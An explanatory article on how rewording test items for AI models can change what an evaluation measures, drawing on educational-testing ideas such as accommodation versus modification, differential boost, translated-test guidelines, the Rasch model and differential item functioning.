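# Rewording test items for AI models: when clarification changes what is measured

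## What an evaluation measures and why evaluators reword it

An evaluation of an AI model is a test in which a tester gives the model a set of questions or tasks, collects the replies and scores them by some rule. Developers rely on evaluations to compare models, regulators to judge whether a model is safe to release, and companies to find out whether it can do a particular job. Most of these models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which take in text and produce text. Most of their tests are therefore made up of written questions and tasks, whose wording someone has to choose.

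Testers often revise that choice. They repair a confusing sentence, add a definition, or tell the model what form the answer should take, usually because a model that misreads a task has had no chance to show whether it can do it. But new wording can also make the task easier in the respect the tester wanted to examine, and the tester can't tell from a higher score alone whether the change did this or only cleared up a misreading. Educational testing has dealt with this problem for decades, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from there.

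### How a reply becomes a score

The smallest unit of an evaluation is the item, a single question or task together with its scoring rule. A benchmark is a standard collection of items that many testers use to compare models. One of the best known is GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic word problems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and divided each into a phenomenon its makers want to study, a task that stands in for the phenomenon, and a metric that turns performance into a number. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the task is to answer short word problems. The metric is exact match, which gives a reply the point only if it agrees with the stored answer.

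A model is rarely given a test item on its own. Testers usually write a template, a fixed text into which their software inserts each question, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*. The template normally contains instructions ("Solve the following problem") and may include a few worked examples with their answers. It often states an answer format, the form a reply must take to be scored at all, such as a letter from a list of options or a number on the last line.

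The model then returns some text, and a scorer grades it. The scorer can be a person, a second language model with a list of grading criteria, or a few lines of code. In the simplest case, the code searches the reply for a final number, compares it with the answer key, and records 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The model's score on the benchmark is the average of these marks.

Many things unrelated to mathematics can go wrong along this path. If the code looks for digits and the model has written "twelve", the model gets a 0. Such scorers are common. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and 40.7% used nothing else. About a fifth called for structured output such as JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data, and a model can know the answer but get the notation wrong.

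### What the score is supposed to stand for

People care about GSM8K scores because of what the scores indicate. Testers call this the construct, meaning the ability or disposition they want to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a model's capability as a construct because no one can measure it directly, as they could a person's height. Testers can instead look for patterns in scores. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should correlate with one another, and more closely than with scores on a geography quiz. If every benchmark correlates equally well with every other, the label "mathematical" is hard to defend, and the scores may reflect only a general knack for benchmarks.

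The NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, defines validity in its *Assessment Glossary* as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what the scores mean and not of the test itself, so the same scores can support one claim and fail to support another. For example, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics questions, but they are less satisfied when people treat the result as a measure of "logical reasoning".

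To succeed on an item, a test-taker needs several skills at once. Those that belong to the construct are target skills. The others are access skills, which the test-taker needs to get through the test but the tester doesn't want to measure. Knowing how to fill in an answer sheet is an access skill for a schoolchild, and following an output format usually is one for a language model. In *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, a handbook chapter on school and professional testing, Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025) regard some help with access skills as plainly legitimate. They recommend that pupils practise with an unfamiliar type of question before the test, but they call practising on the live questions the most egregious way of preparing.

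Construct-irrelevant variance is differences in scores that come from anything other than the construct, such as access skills, luck or a stray hint. Messick described two kinds. Construct-irrelevant difficulty lowers scores, as when a test of subject knowledge requires so much reading that poor readers get lower marks than their knowledge deserves. Construct-irrelevant easiness raises scores, as when a clue in the layout of a question lets some people answer correctly without the ability being tested.

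Deciding which skills are irrelevant to a test takes judgment, and Messick called the question "tricky and contentious". In his example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas might well be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge. But the American teachers' standards of 1989 set a broader goal, "mathematical power", which includes communication. Whether the skill is relevant therefore depends on what the test is meant to measure, and can't be determined from the question alone.

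So a tester needs to define the construct before anyone can judge a change of wording. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% had a definition of what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The remaining fifth or so had no stated construct against which to check whether a rewording reduced the demand on the right skill.

### One problem, four changes

An invented item in the style of GSM8K shows how this works:

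> Two bakers make 30 loaves a day. Each day 4 loaves go unsold. How many loaves do the bakers sell in a fortnight?

The answer in the key is 364, because 30 minus 4 is 26, and 26 times 14 is 364. Suppose the scoring code accepts only "364". A tester who sees models fail might make any of four changes.

| Change | Words added or altered | Skill it relieves |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the ambiguous phrase | "Two bakers *together* make 30 loaves a day." | Guessing which of two meanings the writer intended |
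| Define the unfamiliar word | "A fortnight is 14 days." | Vocabulary |
| State the output format | "Reply with the number only, in digits." | Guessing what the scorer will accept |
| Name the method | "Subtract the unsold loaves from the day's loaves, then multiply by the number of days." | Planning: choosing the operations and their order |

Even the first change, which looks the safest, can alter what the item measures. A model that takes 30 to be each baker's output but makes no other mistake will answer 784 and score 0, which is not evidence of weak arithmetic. But the GSM8K paper names reading comprehension as one source of the problems' difficulty, so reading may be part of what the test is meant to measure. And if a tester wants to know whether a model notices a double meaning, the rewording removes the double meaning the item needs.

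Defining "fortnight" would probably change nothing, because a definition only helps a test-taker who doesn't know the word, and current models almost certainly do. If the item used an obscure old unit of measure instead, the definition would both explain the word and supply a number that the calculation needs. Whether that is harmless depends on whether knowledge of units is part of what the test is meant to measure. When a benchmark requires background knowledge that it isn't meant to measure, Bean and colleagues suggest that the tester can check that knowledge separately and adjust the scores, without changing the items.

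Stating the format helps a model that would otherwise lose the mark by writing "three hundred and sixty-four". It also adds the small demand of following the format, and a strict instruction to reply with only the number may leave the model no room to write out its working. Here too, evaluators can run a separate check. Bean and colleagues advise testing the formatting skill by itself and allowing retries, so that a formatting failure is not mistaken for an arithmetic failure.

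The fourth change gives the model the plan, leaving only a subtraction and a multiplication. If the item is meant to measure multi-step reasoning, this hint presumably removes most of what it was measuring. The hint is fair help if the tester only cares about calculation, because planning is then an access skill. The GSM8K paper leans the other way, treating calculation as the possible distraction and giving its own model a calculator.

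A clarification is a change that lowers the demand on access skills without changing the demand on target skills. Educational testers use a related term, accommodation, for changes in presentation or response that leave the construct intact. The table doesn't show which of the four changes above are clarifications, because it lists the skills but not what the tester set out to measure.

### Two meanings of contamination

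The opposite of a clarification is called contamination, which is confusing because people in AI testing mostly use that word for something else.

Contamination, in the older sense from human testing, is a change in wording, format or help that makes the score reflect something other than the construct. For example, if the bakers' problem is meant to measure planning, adding the sentence that names the method contaminates it, because a model can then get 364 without planning.

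The other sense is more clearly called training-data contamination, which means that test items, or near copies of them, were in the text a model learned from. Suppose someone had posted the original bakers' problem and its answer on a website, and a developer had collected that page for training. The model might then produce 364 from memory, without any change to the item's wording. This has probably happened to GSM8K. When researchers wrote new, similar problems, scores dropped significantly, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign that models had been trained on the originals.

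Contaminated wording and training-data contamination are both forms of what Messick called construct-irrelevant easiness, and he gave an example of each from human testing. An extraneous clue in a question corresponds to contaminated wording, and a sight-reading exercise that uses a piece some of the musicians have already practiced corresponds to training-data contamination. A tester can undo contaminated wording by restoring the old wording, but cannot make a model unlearn a web page by editing the question.

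### Why testers reword anyway

Despite these risks, evaluators have reason to reword some items, because existing benchmarks contain badly written questions. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models, then read by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. One GSM8K problem begins with ten stalls of 20 cows each. A farmer then buys 40 more cows and divides them equally among "the twenty stalls", and the problem asks how many cows are in 8 of the stalls. The answer is 192 if there are ten stalls and 176 if there are twenty, and mathematical ability can't help a model determine which number the author meant. For most of the fifteen benchmarks, wrong answer keys and badly written questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

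Faults of this kind can greatly change a model's ranking. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5% of GSM8K's questions are invalid, and that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterward. Leading models were already scoring around 95%, so a few dozen bad items were enough to decide the order. This is strong evidence that faulty items distort rankings, but weaker evidence for rewording them, because Vendrow and colleagues corrected the wrong answer keys and removed the badly written questions instead of rewording them, on the ground that many had no simple fix.

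Evaluators cannot always discard items, and official guidance now treats rewording as a normal part of the work. In July 2026 a network of government institutes from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, completed what UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes as the network's first best-practice document. That document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, says that a tester seeking the upper limit of a model's ability may need to adjust prompts "to reduce refusals or improve task comprehension". Such adjustment is called elicitation. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), a notice introducing the document, gives the purpose as measuring capabilities fairly.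 It also says that the document does not cover how to interpret results, and whether a reworded test still measures the same construct is largely a question of interpretation.

Confusing wording leads testers to underestimate a model, but wording that helps too much may lead them to overestimate it. A tester who blames every failure on the question will eventually dismiss a real one. Vendrow and colleagues found real failures after they removed the bad questions. Several good models of early 2025 failed a question about a story in which someone stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Asked what "it" refers to, they did not pick the coffee. The question is clear to a human reader, and working out what the pronoun refers to is the skill under test. A tester could easily get a better result by writing "the drink got full of ink", but the item would no longer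 test whether the model can resolve a pronoun.

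## Accommodation and modification in human testing

Many pupils can't take a test in its usual form, so school testers have long had to separate help that gives away an answer, as the reworded coffee question would, from help that only gives a pupil access to the question. Their main American rulebook is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which NCME publishes jointly with the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the American Psychological Association.

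The 2014 edition of the Standards calls any such change an adaptation and classifies adaptations by whether they change the construct. Barbara Plake, who co-chaired the committee that wrote it, defined the two types in AERA's *Essential Guidance and Key Developments in a New Era of Testing* (2014). An accommodation leaves the construct intact and produces scores comparable with everyone else's, while a modification changes the construct and may produce scores that are not comparable.

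Scores sometimes become more comparable when the tester changes the procedure for some people, according to a passage of the Standards that Tindal (2025) quotes in *Rethinking “Standardization” for NAEP to Increase Equity and Access*. For example, a blind pupil cannot read a printed mathematics test, so the same page does not measure the same thing in a blind pupil and a sighted one. Testers normally defend uniform conditions because they make scores comparable, but in such cases the same aim is a reason to change them.

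The *Standards* are being revised. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the new committee in June 2024. NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists an April 10 session on revising the "Foundations" chapters, which cover validity and fairness, and in a companion session AERA and NCME were still asking members for their reactions to proposed changes. Respondents in Zahner, Steedle and colleagues' *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* asked for the new edition to cover AI and machine learning. NCME's *Testing Standards* page still presents the 2014 edition, so its definitions remain in effect for now.

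Testers often don't know whether a change is an accommodation or a modification, even though the definitions are clear enough. Lovett's 2023 training module, *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, uses "accommodation" for both, because for many tests nobody has established empirically whether scores stay comparable.

### The same reader in three tests

Reading a test aloud can be an accommodation or a modification, depending on what the test measures. In Lovett's example, a high-school student with a severe visual impairment takes an American history exam. The school provides a reader, and the score still reflects what the student knows about history. On a test of decoding, the skill of turning printed letters into words, the same reader would do the decoding for the student, and the score would no longer measure that skill.

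Reading comprehension is harder to place because it involves both decoding a text and making sense of it. In *Validity Issues in Accommodating NAEP Reading Tests*, Sireci (2004) considered the question for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the American survey of what pupils know. He argued that if experts agree that reading the test aloud makes it a test of listening comprehension, and if listening and reading ability don't correlate perfectly, then scores with and without this accommodation don't belong on one scale. He did find some contrary evidence in an unpublished factor analysis, which examines which scores rise and fall together. The scores had the same two-factor structure whether or not the test was read aloud. But Sireci judged this evidence insufficient and concluded that reading aloud probably changes the construct.

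He did not conclude that schools should refuse to provide readers. A reader may be appropriate for some pupils even on a reading test, as long as the tester keeps their scores separate from the others and reports the reader as a modification rather than an accommodation.

### Phillips's five questions

In 1994 the testing scholar S. E. Phillips proposed five questions to ask before changing standard test conditions. Lovett updates the wording and applies the questions to a candidate who requests extra time on a certification test for a health profession.

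| Question | What to look for in the extra-time case |
|---|---|
| Does the change alter the test's statistical properties? | Research comparing scores with standard and extended time |
| Does it compromise the measurement of target skills? | The views of content experts and score users on whether speed belongs to the construct |
| Would it also raise the scores of people without a disability? | Research on how much extra time helps each group |
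| Could the candidate adapt to the standard conditions? | Documents showing a need and not merely a preference |
| Is the decision process itself reliable and valid? | The standards for proving a disability and the procedure for reviewing the proof |

The second question comes closest to the definition of an accommodation. If nurses have to act quickly and a test is partly meant to measure whether they can, extra time keeps it from measuring that. The fourth question distinguishes access from comfort, because a quiet room may make a candidate feel better without being necessary for taking the test.

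Researchers have worked mostly on the third question, probably because they can answer it by experiment without settling what the construct is.

### Who should gain from the help

An accommodation that removes a barrier should help people who face the barrier and do nothing for people who don't. Researchers call this the interaction hypothesis. They test it by giving a group with the barrier and a group without it the same test under both standard and accommodated conditions. A weaker version, called differential boost, allows both groups to gain but requires the group with the barrier to gain more.

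The boost is a difference between two differences:

> boost = (B₁ − B₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

B is the average score of the group with the barrier, and C is the average score of the comparison group. The subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the help. Differential boost requires only that B₁ − B₀ be greater than C₁ − C₀. The strict hypothesis also requires C₁ − C₀ to be about zero.

Sireci reports the averages from an experiment by Kosciolek and Ysseldyke (2000), in which 14 special-education pupils and 17 other pupils took two equivalent forms of a reading comprehension test, one with a cassette reading the text aloud. The special-education pupils averaged 661.4 without the cassette and 691.6 with it, a gain of 30.2 points. The other pupils averaged 744.6 without it and 749.8 with it, a gain of 5.2. The boost is the difference between the two gains, 25 points. With so few pupils, even the gain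 of 30.2 fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The boost was positive even though this was a comprehension test, where reading aloud may well change the construct. A decoding test would show the problem more clearly. Reading it aloud would help poor decoders enormously and good decoders, who can already read the words, not at all. That result would fit the strict interaction hypothesis perfectly, but the test would no longer measure decoding. A boost shows that the help supplied something one group lacked more than the other, but not whether that was an access skill or a target skill.

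The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) similarly questions whether higher scores for the intended group are enough to make those scores valid. It also questions whether English learners' scores must be invalid if plainer language helps native speakers too.

### What the experiments found

Sireci, Li and Scarpati, in *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, found more than 150 papers on accommodations, but only 38 analysed data on their effects, and 21 of those were experiments with random assignment. They concluded that the interaction hypothesis as usually stated was "on shaky ground". In most of the relevant studies, all groups gained, and pupils with disabilities or limited English generally gained more. They proposed replacing the strict hypothesis with a weaker one, that these pupils gain more than others even when all groups gain.

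Extra time gave the most consistent results. It helped pupils with disabilities more, but it also helped the others. In Huesman and Frisbie (2000), pupils with learning disabilities gained 0.61 of a school grade in reading, while pupils without them gained 0.38 in one district and 0.09 in another. An earlier experiment by Runyan seemed to support the strict version, since only the students with learning disabilities gained significantly. But Zuriff pointed out that anyone who had finished within the normal time could not gain from more.

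The same general gain from extra time could mean different things, depending on the construct. If speed isn't part of the construct, Sireci argued, the time limit was too tight and everyone should have longer, but if speed is part of it, extra time probably inflates the scores.

The results for reading aloud were mixed, and Sireci and colleagues counted about half the studies as positive. Four of the experiments they describe give enough detail to estimate the gain roughly: Kosciolek and Ysseldyke, Tindal and colleagues (1998), Weston (2002), and Meloy, Deville and Frisbie (2000). The gains below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread, which makes different tests roughly comparable.

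| Experiment | Test | Gain with a disability | Gain without | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tindal and colleagues | Mathematics | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.96 |
| Kosciolek and Ysseldyke | Reading comprehension | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Weston | Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Meloy and colleagues | Four subjects, including reading | about 0.75 | about 0.50 | about 0.25 |

All four boosts are positive, but the one Meloy and colleagues found was not statistically significant, and they advised against general use of reading aloud for pupils with learning disabilities. The largest boost arose partly because the comparison group scored worse with the reader. Similarly, when Abedi and colleagues simplified the English of a mathematics test, the gap between pupils with limited English and the rest narrowed, but Sireci and colleagues point out that this was because the fluent pupils scored worst on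 that version. The boost alone doesn't show this, so the two groups' gains need to appear separately.

In Weston's study, reading aloud helped more on word problems than on plain calculations, and better readers gained less from it, as one would expect if it removed a reading barrier without changing the mathematics. This pattern is better evidence than the overall boost because it shows that the gain was larger where reading was the barrier.

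Simplifying the wording of questions, the change closest to what AI testers do, had small effects. Abedi and Lord reworded 20 mathematics questions and gave them to 1,174 eighth-graders, about a third of whom were English learners. The new versions were only slightly easier, and the English learners did not gain significantly more than the other students. In a larger science study by Abedi, simpler English raised English learners' scores by about 0.2 standard deviations in eighth grade but not in fourth. Plainer wording can evidently leave scores almost unchanged, at least when the original wording wasn't much of an obstacle.

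A Vanderbilt University experiment, *Effects of Testing Accommodations and Item Modifications on Students' Performance*, compared changes to the testing conditions with changes to the items. It involved 103 seventh-graders with an individualized education program, the plan an American school draws up for a pupil with a disability, and 329 without one. The 2 by 4 design crossed these two groups with four test conditions, presumably with or without accommodations and with or without modified items. Accommodations had no effect on mathematics scores. Modified items had a moderate effect, which was nearly twice as large for pupils with a plan as for those without one.

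The null result is weaker than it sounds because only 7% of the pupils in the accommodated condition used any of the accommodations, so the experiment mostly tested the effect of offering them. The result for modified items is consistent with differential boost, but it doesn't show what the editing removed. Pupils found the modified items easier to understand and less mentally demanding, but they might have said the same if the editing had made the mathematics easier. In this experiment, "modification" means editing an item, whether or not the edit changed the construct.

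Editing test items can also have unintended effects. In *Towards accessible assessments*, Cawthon, Leppo and colleagues (2013) found unexpected differences between groups on adapted items, though their samples were small. They urged test makers to check that each change has the intended effect.

### Two boxes or a continuum

Dembitzer and Kettler (2018), in *Testing Adaptations*, object to sorting changes into two categories and propose a continuum instead. It runs from appropriate adaptations, which leave the target construct alone, to inappropriate ones, which affect it. They argue that testers should ask whether a change affects access skills or the target construct, and have paid too much attention to whether it affects the test's content. A tester would first consider which access skills the test-taker lacks, then find the available adaptations, and then analyse the target construct.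 Dembitzer and Kettler doubt that differential boost should be the first test of an adaptation, because judging an adaptation depends on how the construct is defined.

The objection matters a good deal for AI evaluation, where most changes are to the wording of the test. Lovett's definition covers only changes to how a test is administered, not to its content. Taken literally, it would rule out adding "together" to the bakers' problem, even if the correction is harmless. It is more useful to ask which skill the new word makes less necessary.

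Their continuum makes room for a change that mostly reduces the demand on an access skill but also slightly reduces the demand on a target skill, such as defining an obscure unit of measure. It doesn't make the judgment much easier, because its two ends still depend on a yes-or-no question about the construct, and Rodriguez and Thurlow note that the construct is itself a source of "significant ambiguity". "Accommodation" and "modification" remain useful names for the clear cases.

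### What counts as a barrier for a model

A pupil who asks to have a test read aloud usually has evidence independent of the disputed score, such as an eye test or a diagnosis. A language model has no such records. If a tester infers from a low score that the prompt was unclear, then rewrites it until the score rises, the only evidence that the prompt was unclear is the score itself, and the same reasoning would justify adding almost any hint.

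Bean and colleagues advise checking formatting skill separately, which is the nearest equivalent of a diagnosis. For the bakers' problem, an evaluator could ask the model to solve sums as easy as 2 + 3, with the same instructions and scorer. If the model fails many of these, the evaluator has documented a formatting barrier.

Sireci and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fuchs and colleagues (2000) gave children short mathematics tests with and without each accommodation, and worked out how much pupils without disabilities typically gained. A pupil with a learning disability qualified for the accommodation on the main test only by gaining clearly more than that. Teachers' judgments matched the results poorly, and teachers recommended accommodations for too many pupils. There is no obvious reason to expect AI evaluators to be better at guessing which models need a clearer prompt.

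For the comparison group, an evaluator can use models that pass the access check. In an invented example, model A often fails the easy sums because of their format, while model B almost never does. Adding "Reply with the number only, in digits" raises A from 50% to 80% on the word problems and B from 84% to 86%. The boost is 30 − 2, or 28 percentage points, as one would hope from a clarification.

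But suppose the evaluator adds the sentence that names the method, and A rises from 50% to 70% while B rises from 84% to 88%. The boost is still 16 points. Model A may have gained more because it is worse at planning, and weaker models are often worse at both formatting and planning. B also has less room to improve, a problem similar to the one Zuriff raised about the extra-time experiment. A positive boost between two models is therefore poor evidence that a change was a clarification. The evaluator also needs to know whether the new words would help a solver that lacks the target skill.

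Comparing items avoids some of this. Weston's pupils gained most on the items with the most reading, and a tester can look for the same pattern within a single model. If an instruction about digits helps because of formatting, it should help on items where the model had been writing numbers as words and do little elsewhere. If scores rise just as much on items the model was already answering in digits, the instruction is affecting something other than formatting. Because the model serves as its own comparison group, the tester doesn't have to find another model that is equally good at arithmetic but better at formatting.

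Experiments with models can also be cleaner. Kosciolek and Ysseldyke needed two equivalent forms and had to vary the order of the two conditions, because children learn from a first attempt. An evaluator can give a model the same item in both wordings, in separate sessions with no memory carried between them, and repeat each many times.

Phillips's fourth question, whether the test-taker could adapt to the standard conditions, is harder to apply to AI models. A developer might be able to train a model to follow the format, much as Lovett suggests that schools consider teaching a missing access skill before offering an accommodation. Whether the training is worth doing depends on what the score is for. Lovett warns that results obtained with an accommodation may not hold in situations where nobody provides it. If a company's software will always send the model the instruction about digits,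 the company should test the model with that instruction. If customers will type their own questions, a score obtained with the instruction may measure the model's arithmetic well but overstate how often customers will get a usable answer.

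## When two wordings count as the same item

Evaluators who compare wording variants (phrasings meant to pose the same item) usually assume that the variants are equivalent. They may mean that the variants have the same meaning, so a competent reader would accept the same answers to each. They may also mean that the variants are equally difficult, so a given model succeeds equally often on each, or that they measure the same construct, so success on any of them is evidence of the same ability. Testers normally check only for meaning, but variants with the same meaning may still differ in difficulty or in the construct they measure.

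### Same meaning, different test

"What is 47 times 23?" and "What is XLVII times XXIII?" have the same answer, 1,081, but the Roman numerals make the question harder for most people. In the question about coffee stirred with a pen, replacing "it" with "the drink" keeps the meaning for a human reader but changes what the question tests, because no pronoun is left to resolve.

Translation raises the same difficulty. In *Adapting Achievement Tests into Multiple Languages for International Assessments*, the psychometrician Ronald Hambleton points out that a Spanish version of an English reading test can't show how well pupils read English, however faithful the translation. Translating a mathematics test into Spanish may be fine, unless the test is meant to show how well pupils handle mathematics questions in English.

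Sometimes a tester has to change an item's meaning to preserve the construct. Judd, Colon and colleagues (2023), in *Neuropsychological Application of the International Test Commission's (ITC) Guidelines*, note that the content of tests of brain function often needs to be cognitively similar across languages rather than semantically similar. For example, if a patient has to repeat a list of words from memory, a literal translation might replace short, common words with long, rare ones, so matching the words' length and familiarity matters more than matching their meaning.

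### The rules for translated tests

The International Test Commission (ITC) issues the best-known rules for moving a test between languages. *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017), written by a committee that Hambleton chaired, has 18 guidelines. They cover what testers should settle before they begin, how to make the adapted test, how to gather evidence that it works, and how to administer it, interpret its scores and document the work. The committee mainly had translation in mind, but it also mentions simplifying a test's language for non-native speakers, which is close to what AI evaluators do when they reword test items.

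Under Guideline 2, test makers should establish before adapting a test that the construct overlaps enough between the populations for the scores to serve their purpose. Hambleton reports that countries in a 1995 international study of mathematics and science could at first agree on so little common mathematics that the organisers nearly abandoned the study. For AI evaluators, the populations might be two models, or models and people. Mental arithmetic tests a person's working memory, for instance, but a model hardly needs any if it can write out every step or call a calculator.

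Guideline 4 deals with who should judge the adaptation. Hernández, Hidalgo and colleagues (2020), in *International Test Commission guidelines for test adaptation*, turned the guidelines into a checklist of 29 criteria, and their team includes professional translators and experts in the construct, the cultures involved and test construction. Fluency is not enough, as Hambleton illustrates with a translator who doesn't know to keep the answer choices about equally long, so that length becomes a clue to the right one. Someone polishing a prompt can easily make the same mistake.

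Expert readers still miss some problems, so guideline 8 calls for pilot data and guideline 10 for statistical evidence that the construct, the method of testing and the individual items are equivalent. Hambleton found that some German translations took longer to read than the English originals because German words are longer, so German pupils with the same time limit were under slightly more time pressure. The German test might be valid within Germany and still be unsuitable for comparing Germans with Americans, and checking what the sentences mean would not reveal this.

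Under guideline 17, testers document every change and the evidence for equivalence. Hambleton describes an international assessment in which one country's translators simplified the language of the mathematics questions by one grade level, so that the questions would test only mathematics. The organisers learned of this because the translators reported it. The change may well have been a clarification, but only one country's pupils received it, so comparisons with other countries were no longer meaningful. An evaluator who tidies a prompt for one model and compares its score with other models' published scores risks the same error.

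Researchers cite these guidelines more than they follow them. Hernández and colleagues report over 18,000 mentions by 2016, but they also describe a review by Rios and Sireci in which most of the studies did not follow the guidelines.

### What back-translation catches and misses

Back-translation is a popular way to check whether a translated test keeps its meaning. One translator puts the test into the new language, another translates it back, and someone compares the result with the original. An evaluator could do something similar with a reworded prompt by asking a colleague who has seen only the new wording to restate the task.

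Behr, in *Assessing the use of back translation*, studied back-translation using records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. When additional people repeated the comparison of original and back-translation, they did not consistently find the same flaws. Native speakers who read the translations directly found many problems that back-translation had hidden, and some of the problems flagged through back-translation were false alarms.

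Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give an example of each outcome from the German version:

| Original English | Back-translation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| charities (e.g. fundraising, *campaigning*) | *election campaigning* | Caught a real error: the German word covers only elections |
| I have felt downhearted and *depressed* | I've felt low and *depressed* | Missed an error: the German has "depressiv", which sounds more clinical |
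| a *club, society or an association* | an *association, a collective or a federation* | False alarm: the German was acceptable |

Even a perfect back-translation checks only meaning. Hambleton gives the example of a passage about snow and ice, which can be translated accurately into another language and back and still mean little to pupils in a hot country. He prefers double translation, in which two people translate independently and a third reconciles their versions, because reviewers then look at the text that pupils will read. Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) also recommend team translation in their survey guidelines. Behr and Hanke favour it too, but in 2019 they saw a lack of data on how well each method works and were still planning an experiment to compare them.

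### A rewording in the Rasch model

To find out whether a rewording changes the difficulty, testers need responses and some model of how ability and difficulty combine. The simplest is the Rasch model:

> P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits on the same scale, and a test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

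Suppose the bakers' problem has a difficulty of 0.5 in its original wording and −0.2 after the tester adds "together". A model of ability 0 solves the original 38% of the time, since 1 / (1 + e^0.5) is about 0.38, and the reworded version 55% of the time.

| Ability | Original (b = 0.5) | Reworded (b = −0.2) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 18% | 31% | 13 |
| 0 | 38% | 55% | 17 |
| 1 | 62% | 77% | 15 |
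| 3 | 92% | 96% | 4 |

The item became 0.7 logits easier for every model, although the gains range from 4 to 17 percentage points. The strongest model gained least because it was already getting nearly everything right. Comparing shifts in logits instead of raw gains therefore partly avoids the ceiling effects that complicate differential boost.

If the shift is equal for all models, the tester can correct for it. Suppose some models took the old test and others took the new one, with only this item reworded. The tester uses the unchanged items, called anchors, to place all the models on one ability scale, then estimates the reworded item's difficulty on that scale. Models that took the easier version then get no unearned credit. Guideline 12 covers this kind of linking. But the correction only accounts for difficulty. Adding a sentence that names the method could also make the bakers' problem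 0.7 logits easier for every model, but it would remove the planning from the problem, and adjusting the scale can't restore that.

If the shift differs by model, scores on the new wording no longer give a fair comparison of ability. For example, two models of ability 0 might each solve the original 38% of the time. If the new wording makes the item 0.7 logits easier for one and no easier for the other, they will score 55% and 38%. This 17-point gap doesn't reflect a difference in ability, and no single difficulty value for the new wording fits both models.

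### Invariance, and items that break it

Measurement invariance means that test-takers of equal ability have the same expected score, whatever their group and whichever version they take. Psychometricians distinguish several levels of it. At the weakest, the same items cluster together in every group, which supports the claim that the test measures the same construct. At a stronger level, a given difference in ability also produces the same difference in scores in every group. Comparing groups' averages requires a still stronger level, at which equal ability means equal expected scores. Under Guideline 16, testers may therefore make only the comparisons supported by the level of invariance they have established.

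When a single item breaks the rule, it shows differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that test-takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of getting it right. A gap in raw scores doesn't establish DIF, because one group may be better at the subject.

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (November 2026), Dhar, Peng and Søgaard looked for differential item functioning (DIF) in two translated benchmarks. They gave about a hundred models the 250 arithmetic problems of MGSM, which are drawn from GSM8K, in eleven languages, and Global MMLU, a multi-subject test, in seven. They used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. They then checked which of the other items had become harder or easier than in English, after allowing for some languages being harder overall.

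On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the MMLU items had shifted significantly. For Swahili the figures were 63% and 69%. Among the items with significant shifts, the chance of a correct answer moved by roughly 38 percentage points. Sameness of meaning evidently gives little assurance of sameness of difficulty, at least across languages. The models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, though, and larger ones may handle Swahili more evenly. A rewording within English is also a smaller change than a translation. (How far scores move under paraphrase is a separate empirical matter.)

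Model rankings were more stable across languages than individual items were. Dhar and colleagues selected half the items by their difficulty in one language and used them to rank models in another. The median correlation with the full benchmark's ranking was 0.95 for MGSM and 0.88 for MMLU. Item shifts can partly cancel over a whole test, so a benchmark with many unstable items may still put models in roughly the right order. A tester who draws conclusions from a few items can't rely on this cancellation.

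Changing one word can affect one model's score without affecting another's. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) gave three models an English translation of an Italian test on relative motion, running each question 30 times. One question translated "solidale al corpo" as "comoving", and GPT-5.2 answered it wrongly in 97% of runs. In physics, "comoving" has associations with Einstein's relativity that the Italian phrase lacks. After the researchers replaced it with "attached", GPT-5.2 answered correctly in 80% of runs. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% with either word.

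For GPT-5.2, that is a shift of nearly 5 logits. The Gemini models' perfect scores could hide a small shift, but hardly one that large, because Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 on the whole test, an average of 89% to 73%, is too small to offset it. The researchers also switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning mode, so the result may not hold for the model as people normally use it. Still, a translator could defend "comoving", and back-translation might well have returned the original Italian.

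### Items that work differently for models and people

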